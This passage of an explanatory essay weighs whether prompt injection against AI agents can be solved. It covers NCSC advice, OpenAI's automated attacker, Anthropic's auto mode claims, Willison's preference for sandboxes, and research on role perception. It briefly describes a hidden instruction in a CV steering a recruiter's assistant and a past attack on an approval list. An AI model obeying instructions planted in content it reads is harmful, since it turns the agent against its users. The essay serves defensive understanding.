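The National Cyber Security Centre expects defences to reduce the risk of prompt injection but not eliminate it. David C advises buyers to distrust any product that claims to "stop" attacks. He fears a wave of breaches like the one SQL injection caused if companies add language models to most of their applications without planning for prompt injection. He recommends a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model reads something from another party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. While reading a CV, the recruiter's assistant could then do only what the candidate could do. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the centre called in August for sandboxing, oversight and tight access controls for agents.

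OpenAI also considers a complete cure unlikely but is more hopeful about gradual progress. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2025), it compared prompt injection to scams, which are also unlikely ever to disappear completely. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it's had to protect its Atlas AI browser* quotes OpenAI as expecting that responding quickly to attacks can "materially reduce real-world risk over time". OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker that looks for weaknesses so that the company can fix them before criminals use them. This resembles the bug-finding and patching that Google found useful but insufficient for memory safety.

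Anthropic's staff have made the strongest claims. In July 2026 Cat Wu of the Claude Code team told Willison that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack". When Willison called this a big claim, Wu added that auto mode doesn't catch everything, but that the risk of prompt injection and data theft is far lower with it than with an average human reviewer. Later that month Boris Cherny called Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet".

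Wu's claim covers only attacks that Anthropic's testers had found, so it is compatible with David C's view. Anthropic also argues that safeguards don't help if users turn them off. Gusto, a company that uses Claude Code, adopted auto mode because constant requests for approval were pushing its engineers towards skipping the checks. But Shihipar said that auto mode has to be "basically flawless" for Claude to work alone over long periods, a much higher standard than outperforming a tired reviewer. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

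Willison (2026) accepts that training by the leading companies has made attacks "much harder to pull off", but still wouldn't use an agent where an injection could cause irreversible damage. He distrusts protections that rely on AI because they don't behave the same way every time, and prefers the fixed limits of a sandbox. He also likes a feature of Anthropic's remote coding environments that lets an agent use a service without holding the password. Separate software adds the password to each request, so a misled agent can't reveal it, although it could still misuse the service.

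The failures of Claude Cowork's approved list and of the sandboxes Fogel described show that ordinary software can have security holes too, which is a fair objection to Willison's view. In Willison's favour, a developer can usually find the faulty rule and correct it, as Anthropic did after Paul's attack.

Ye and colleagues think the problem lies inside the model. They predict a "perpetual whack-a-mole game" unless models achieve "genuine role perception" (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *Interesting Paper Exploring Prompt Injection*). Their finding that a text's style can outweigh its role tag supports this diagnosis. The prediction is less certain, because nobody has yet built a general-purpose model with reliable role perception and tested whether attackers could still mislead it.

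Clive Robinson, a commenter on Schneier's post, argues that even a completely rebuilt language model would not perceive roles infallibly. He says people have never come close to doing so either, and that this is why cybercrime has become the largest kind of financial crime. He may be right, but better role perception would still reduce the weakness that makes prompt injection possible. Other kinds of deception would remain. A CV assistant with perfect role perception would not follow the candidate's hidden instruction, but it might still accept a false claim about ten years in accounting.
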